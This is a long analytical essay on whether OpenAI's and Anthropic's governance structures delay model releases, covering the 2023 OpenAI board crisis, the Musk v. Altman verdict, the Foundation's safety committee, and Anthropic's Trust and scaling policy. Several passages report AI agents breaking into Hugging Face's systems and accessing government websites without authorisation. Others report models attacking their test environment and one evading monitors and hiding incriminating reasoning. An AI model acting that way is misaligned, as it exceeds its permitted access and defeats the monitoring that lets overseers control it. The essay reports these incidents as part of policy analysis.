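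It was not the only reason. Campbell said she supported Altman's return because she understood it was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating, and Slashdot's report adds that she feared it would collapse into Microsoft. Murati said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, but did not get one that satisfied her. Field (2026) argues in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents mostly make Murati's own story more confusing. She had, after all, supplied much of the case for removing Altman. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own shares. He also thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

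Microsoft made the employees' threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and considered the board's handling of it "amateur city". He offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and Toner testified that the offer extended to any other OpenAI employee. Nadella told jurors he wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so staff who moved there could have carried on with much of the same work.

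By Sutskever's account, the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but the other directors were more open to the idea. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. But nobody claimed that Anthropic was close, and the directors considered the merger because they had lost control of their company and needed somebody to run it.

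At a meeting with Toner, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

An ordinary company's directors could hardly tell shareholders that destroying the company was an acceptable outcome. A charity's director could seriously take that position, because a charity exists for its mission and may have to give up its business if the business is doing harm. But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work. The staff would have gone to Microsoft, which no charity controls, and the directors would have been left in charge of very little. The move might have disrupted releases for some months, but there is no particular reason to think they would have been slower after that.

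On Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. The crisis did delay one product, the GPT Store, a marketplace for customized versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to open it in November 2023 but opened it in January 2024.

The episode is weak evidence about non-profit boards in general, because these directors made mistakes that others might avoid. They did not interview most of the people named in the memo, consult their largest investor or explain themselves to the staff. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of more employees. It would still have depended on that investor, which could hire OpenAI's staff and already had rights to its models. That dependence came from the money OpenAI had raised since 2019, and the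 directors' formal powers had not changed.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. His claims had a three-year time limit, and he filed in 2024. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

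The verdict did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, so it did not vindicate OpenAI's conduct. But it removed a threat to the company's new structure, which Musk had asked the court to undo.

The court did not examine whether OpenAI had released its models too soon. The judge refused to let Musk's lawyers have an expert witness discuss the risk of human extinction, telling them, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

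David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, came closest to saying how a charity's board should handle releases. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a non-profit board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. The court never decided whether the assumption was true.

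## Has the OpenAI Foundation slowed releases since the 2025 restructuring?

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has delayed some of the company's models, but outsiders don't know which ones or for how long. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for delays. The committee took on its present role in September 2024, so both requests may have come before the October 2025 restructuring.

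OpenAI also delayed two of its most capable models in August and September 2026. It explained the delays in some detail and described them as the company's own decisions. The Foundation's part in them is unclear.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who criticised OpenAI's plans from the start, counted 20 of them in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

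The Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion at the time. The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, a right that comes from a separate class of shares. Other shareholders can help to remove directors, but removing one this way takes a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board can be removed this way in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it.

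OpenAI's directors must usually balance profit against the public benefit, but safety and security decisions are an exception. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, directors making those decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot take revenue into account when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

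A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision. If OpenAI went from four new models a year to twelve, and each one passed its tests, the faster schedule might never come up as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

The memorandum also keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the charity and confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. But Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so the settlement preserved an existing power to halt releases rather than adding one.

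The charity's control shrank in other ways. It used to control the whole business. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could in principle have built AGI and declined to sell it. *Not For Private Gain* points out that this exclusion is gone.

### How the committee would halt a release

The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, describes the early steps. The memorandum and The Decoder's report on the committee's 2024 powers describe the others.

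1. OpenAI's staff test the model, and an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards.
2. OpenAI's executives approve or reject the recommendation.
3. If it is a major release, senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests.
4. The committee lets the release go ahead, asks for more information, requires further safeguards or halts it.
5. The company complies, because a contract with the Foundation gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security.
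6. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace its directors, and California could take a breach of the memorandum to court.

OpenAI has not published that contract, or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell how many members must agree to a halt or whether a model needs the committee's explicit approval before release. Kolter told Fortune that the committee could "request delays", which sounds weaker than the power to require them described in the memorandum, though he may have phrased it that way to be polite.

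The committee may have more effect by setting general rules than by halting individual models. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework that sets launch criteria, and a stricter threshold in that framework would apply to every later model. Either power is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which led to a staff revolt when the board used it in 2023, because few employees would threaten to resign over a three-week delay.

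### Who sits on the committee

At the restructuring, the committee had four members: Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All except Kolter were also directors of the company. Altman had left the committee in 2024.

Three of the four might therefore approve a revenue plan that depends on a new model one day and have to decide the next, without considering revenue, whether to halt that model. The memorandum requires yearly training on these separate duties. One advantage of the overlap is that directors of the company should hear about launches in advance, whereas the outside directors were not told about ChatGPT before its launch.

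According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the clearest case on the committee, because Quora's chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. He also owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment critics published in October 2026. Nobody has shown that these ties affected a vote on a release.

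Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems behave as intended, and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he attends the company's board meetings without a vote and that, in his government job, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

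Christiano is well able to question OpenAI's tests, and a company that only wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to have chosen him. But OpenAI had to appoint somebody, because its agreements with both states required it to have a second director serving only on the charity's board by late October. If nobody else has left the committee, three of its five members are still directors of the company.

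The committee also seems to have no staff of its own. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but they work for the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any of them helps oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

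The memorandum gives the Foundation the right to any staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. But the Foundation has no people to use that right, so its part-time directors mostly have to judge a model from what the company tells them.

### The charity's stake in OpenAI's success

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. A 1% fall in the value of its equity alone would have cost it $1.4 billion, 34 times what it gave away.

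The Foundation's directors cannot keep this money for themselves, so a delay would not make them poorer, as it might OpenAI's employees. It could still leave the Foundation with less money for causes they believe in, such as curing diseases. The memorandum excludes shareholders' financial interests from safety decisions, and the Foundation is a shareholder, so on a plain reading its directors must ignore its wealth too. That is hard to do, and nobody can easily check whether they have.

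The share rights, valued at $26.8 billion, are presumably the warrant that Not For Private Gain described in 2025. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards speed. The effect on any one release is probably small, because the target requires growth of about 17% a year for 15 years, and a month's delay would barely change the chance of reaching it. The warrant is a stronger reason to avoid a slowdown lasting years.

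### The delays on record

| What OpenAI delayed | For how long | Who publicly asked for or announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed models | Unknown | The committee, by formal request |
| Other unnamed models | Unknown | The committee, by asking for more data |
| Some frontier training, after July 2026 | Two weeks; one large run until 28 August | The company |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear, probably weeks | The company |
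| GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date when announced on 28 September | The company, after its researchers raised concerns |

The evidence for the committee's own delays comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman. He said that, besides the two formal requests, the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model "many other times", and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. He was under oath, but it helped OpenAI's case to show that its charity had real power. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they didn't mind.

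OpenAI itself paused some work after an incident it disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The new monitoring adds a continuing overhead equal to roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors.

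GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave its first warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released Astra two days later.

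That was 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcements when it would otherwise have released the model. OpenAI also staged part of the release, making Astra public but at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

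OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. By early September, California's attorney general was also looking into the Hugging Face incident, which gave OpenAI another reason for caution. A company without a non-profit parent would probably also have paused after its agents broke into another firm's computers.

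If the committee's approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must at least have allowed Astra's release. It is hard to judge whether that was lax. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

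OpenAI had also promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August it said it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI then rated Astra Critical before publishing the new rules, so it was choosing safeguards as it went along.

Later in September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised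 behaviour.

This delay is the clearest sign since the restructuring that OpenAI will hold back a finished product for safety reasons. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, but the timing alone is poor evidence that he influenced the decision. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a public delay may have been useful to the company.

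At least one release since the restructuring went ahead amid a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation.

### Influence that leaves no record

The committee may have slowed OpenAI more than these cases suggest. By Kolter's account, most of the delays it caused came from questions before final review, and OpenAI does not announce those delays. Staff who expect hard questions may also run another week of tests before they present a model. A lack of halts could therefore mean either that everyone takes the committee seriously or that it approves everything.

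Minutes of the committee's meetings would help tell the two apart, especially if they recorded a case where executives wanted to release a model and the committee refused. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its powers, and what it knew about the events that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

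### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for control by its charity but not the intent behind them. It calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests it was a public relations move. The OpenAI Foundation says its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI may have appointed a real critic when it needed good publicity.

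The report card is less convincing on safety. It says OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the memorandum keeps the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since. The critics also note that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the work of two of them.

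Outside assessors have examined OpenAI's models more closely than they have examined its committee. In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring agreements point by point. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may govern safety decisions, citing the company's recent incidents. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, with Kolter's testimony as its evidence.

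## Do mission-driven companies hold models back?

Anthropic has twice kept its most capable model from the public for safety reasons, first for most of a year from spring 2022 and then for nine weeks in spring 2026. Both delays probably cost it sales, but neither seems to have come from the legal structure Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Its leaders made the first decision before most of that structure existed, and the second before it had taken full effect.

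### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives the company's public purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite this purpose to justify holding a model back or, because it includes developing advanced AI, to justify releasing one quickly.

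According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's founders thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because that legal form does not make directors answerable to the public. So in May 2023 the company created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a trust run by five outsiders, who use it to elect some of the directors. The shares pay nothing, so the trustees have no financial stake in how well a model sells or whether it is late. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

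The Trust gained real power over the board only recently. Its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the company's charter at the time. Dario Amodei therefore had the deciding vote when the board split evenly. The Trust could have regained its majority by filling Kreps's seat, but the seat was still empty in late October.

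The trustees are distinguished, but AI safety is not their main field. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four serving in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. The current trustees can ask whether executives followed their own procedures. To judge whether a new model's safeguards will hold, they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff or hire experts.

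### What the listing changed

Anthropic rearranged control of its board when it went public in November 2026.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the Trust fills alone | Four | Three |
| Seats shareholders fill | Two by holders of common shares, one by investors with preferred shares | Three, in a vote where the founders hold 50.1% |
| Seats that need agreement | None under the charter | One, which the Trust nominates and others can refuse |

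The director whose appointment needs agreement could decide any vote on which the other six are split evenly. Ortutay reports that the Trust cannot appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic created another class of shares to give them that vote. Removing a director for misconduct doesn't require the committee's consent.

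Suppose the Trust's three directors want to delay a model for six months and the founders' three do not. If the seventh director sides with the founders, Anthropic releases the model. The Trust can try to replace that director, but the founders can object and have the staff decide. Many employees joined because they care about safety, so they might well back the Trust. But they also own shares whose value could fall if the company's best model were late. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

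The founders have much less to fear from outside shareholders. Their 50.1% of the vote comes from a single share that pays nothing and that new share issues cannot dilute. Buyers of the listed shares split the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them in the filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Before the listing, investors had chosen one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. So going public formally made Anthropic's board less answerable to investors.

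It may also have protected the Trust. AI Lab Watch had complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, on terms nobody outside the company had seen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October. If the power still exists and depends on votes, investors can no longer use it without the founders' support.

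Even without votes, investors can put pressure on Anthropic. They set the price of the shares it uses to pay staff and raise money, and their analysts can ask why a model is late, as Google's did in July. The founders' own shareholdings add to this pressure. Each has about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, but the remaining 20% was worth roughly $5 billion at the end of the first day's trading.

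### Who decides on a release?

Anthropic has not made clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The Trust appointed both. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt a release, but no comparable power for Anthropic's committee is public.

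The Trust has some influence beyond choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter also requires Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust's power over ordinary releases is indirect. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine directors' everyday decisions. If they disagree with a decision, they have to remove directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

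A model can reach millions of people in a day, but replacing a director takes much longer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is therefore better suited to changing how the company makes future release decisions than to stopping a particular release.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, several months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it then. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and was wary of demonstrating what a frontier model could do, even without publishing how it worked. By the time of the essay, it had started to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

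Anthropic released Claude gradually. A few companies, including Notion and Quora, tested it for some months before Anthropic announced it on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Businesses then had to ask for access. Anthropic did not open its own chatbot to the public until July, and then only in the United States and Britain.

Amodei has since given a more dramatic reason, that releasing Claude first might have started an arms race and left too little time to build the technology safely. He has also said that the delay was commercially expensive and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Both explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, and the story makes Anthropic look good. Still, the company gave the core of it within a year of the decision, and it had little to gain in March 2023 from telling customers it had been holding back a product.

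Anthropic's decision to hold its model back was easier at the time than it looks now. The company had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it did not need revenue urgently, and hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. It also had a small staff and no experience serving millions of users. Like OpenAI at the time of GPT-2, it was a young lab with no existing sales to lose. Its restraint is good evidence of what its leaders wanted, but weaker evidence of what they would do with shareholders to answer to and $17 billion of quarterly revenue at stake.

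Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may have slowed other labs, but by a few months at most. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was trained, the public would have had a capable chatbot perhaps six to eight months before ChatGPT, though the gap would probably have been shorter because turning a model into a product takes time. Other labs might then have started racing that much earlier.

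Holding a model back may not slow deployment, because a rival can react to a model that nobody has released. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's work on Claude helped bring forward a launch that Anthropic had hoped not to provoke. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had much less reason to wait, and it announced Claude three and a half months later.

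### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

After talking with Anthropic's leaders, some people in AI safety believed that the company would stay near the frontier but not advance it. The idea fit the company's strategy, because a lab just behind the frontier could study dangerous models and influence policy without giving its rivals a reason to go faster.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, according to Anthropic's own figures. Several people who had believed the promise, or repeated it to others, said Anthropic had broken it. Others replied that the company had never made such a promise in public.

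The public record partly supports both sides. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress, but that it needed to work with the most capable models to do useful safety research. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. Anthropic said in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, so investors had little reason to expect it to stay in second place.

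Claude 3 was a modest advance. GPT-4 had been public for nearly a year, and OpenAI was presumably preparing something better. The episode matters more as evidence about informal promises. Nobody could check this promise, its supporters disagreed about its wording, and outsiders could see no effect on when Anthropic released Claude 3.

By October 2026 Anthropic was openly trying to lead the field. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the core of its business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

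### The promise to pause

Anthropic made one public promise to slow down, in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. The policy was the first framework of its kind from an AI company. It set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help produce biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

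Anthropic's promise was always less firm than it sounded, because it had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the clause through its versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, it could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since Anthropic had several close competitors, that condition was no longer far-fetched.

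Anthropic (2026) credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with making it build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these safeguards, part of the policy's third level of protection, in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement. It does not list delaying a model among the policy's successes.

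On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause. One reason was that the policy's highest levels of protection "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

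That argument is incomplete, because under the old policy a lab that could not build the safeguards it needed was supposed to stop. So Anthropic also had to argue that stopping while others continued would do harm. It wrote in the new policy that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", while less careful companies took the lead.

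How convincing this argument is depends on how much one lab's restraint achieves. In Gan's race model, one of three labs slowing down alone achieved about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. However, the model leaves out the safety research and influence on governments that Anthropic says it would lose. The argument also relies on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which Anthropic itself has to judge, and OpenAI's Charter had the same weakness.

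Anthropic's other main reason was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. This meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Faster releases therefore made it harder to gather the evidence that would have justified slowing down.

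Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause with a short list of things Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, mainly keeping its existing protections, and a longer list of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

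Version 3.0 also changed when some of the rules apply. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic must pursue its own roadmap goals.

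Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but then warmed to it. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending the release would not have the same effect. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also argue that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences would have been so serious. On balance, they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep.

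Others complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and never corrected them, which gives them little reason to trust the new commitments. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

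The critics seem right about the history. A commitment that a company can withdraw as soon as it might become a burden does not bind the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had led to any known pause. Williams and Freund are more persuasive about the alternatives, since keeping the old text would not have made a pause much more likely. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for instance by requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level.

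Version 3.0 does contain one such check. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a direct say in those releases. But the rule is part of a voluntary policy that Anthropic can rewrite, as it did in February.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

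Six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic held back the most capable model it had built. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. Anyone with the model could have looked for more flaws and used them to break into computers.

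Anthropic gave access to the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to fix software before attackers had similar tools. Members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Over the next nine weeks, the partners searched their own code for flaws and fixed what they could, while Anthropic developed safeguards for a wider release. It tried them first on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it released to the public later in April. The model had filters to detect and block dangerous hacking requests, and security professionals could apply to have some of the limits lifted.

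On 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, but kept Mythos Preview restricted. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, so the public initially had only brief access to Fable 5.

The nine-week interval was useful but short. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what its partners had learned and repaired, but Fable 5 came out 27 days before that deadline. Maintainers of small open-source projects, who often work unpaid, would have struggled to fix and distribute so many repairs in that time. Anthropic was evidently relying on Fable 5's safeguards to protect still-unfixed software.

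This delay cost Anthropic two months of general sales of its best model, when it already had large revenues and was preparing to go public. That is a stronger test of its motives than the 2022 decision. But Opus models continued to sell, and large companies got a reason to work closely with Anthropic. Mythos Preview was also expensive to run, at five times the price of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so some observers suspected that it could not have served the model to everyone anyway. An ordinary company might also have hesitated to release a tool that could break into its own customers' systems.

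Anthropic delayed its own general release by nine weeks, but this delayed the public's first access to a model of similar skill by perhaps two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and the UK AI Security Institute found that it was about as good as Mythos Preview at the institute's hardest hacking tasks. However, OpenAI's filters kept ordinary users from freely using all of that ability.

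None of Anthropic's formal commitments seems to have required the delay. When it announced the model, the company said the decision did not follow from its scaling policy, and version 3.0 of that policy had removed the earlier references to cyber operations. The Trust's appointees were half of the board on 7 April and did not become a majority until a week later. They may have supported the decision or even pressed for it, but Anthropic has not said so.

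In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants its rivals to accept the rest of the plan too. Holding back one model for nine weeks while continuing to train the next is consistent with that position, and does not mean that Anthropic will now slow down whenever it sees danger.

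### The same legal form at xAI

Elon Musk's xAI shows that benefit corporation status may matter little by itself. Musk set up the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, whose directors had duties to the public much like those of Anthropic's directors. That month he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

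In November xAI released its chatbot, Grok, to a small group of users, describing it as "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, got access about a month later. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so a quick release was less dangerous than it would have been for a frontier model, but nothing suggests that the company's legal duties slowed it down.

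xAI was in a hurry both before and after it gave up its benefit corporation status. It had dropped the status by May 2024, which CNBC discovered more than a year later. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model. It published the report in August.

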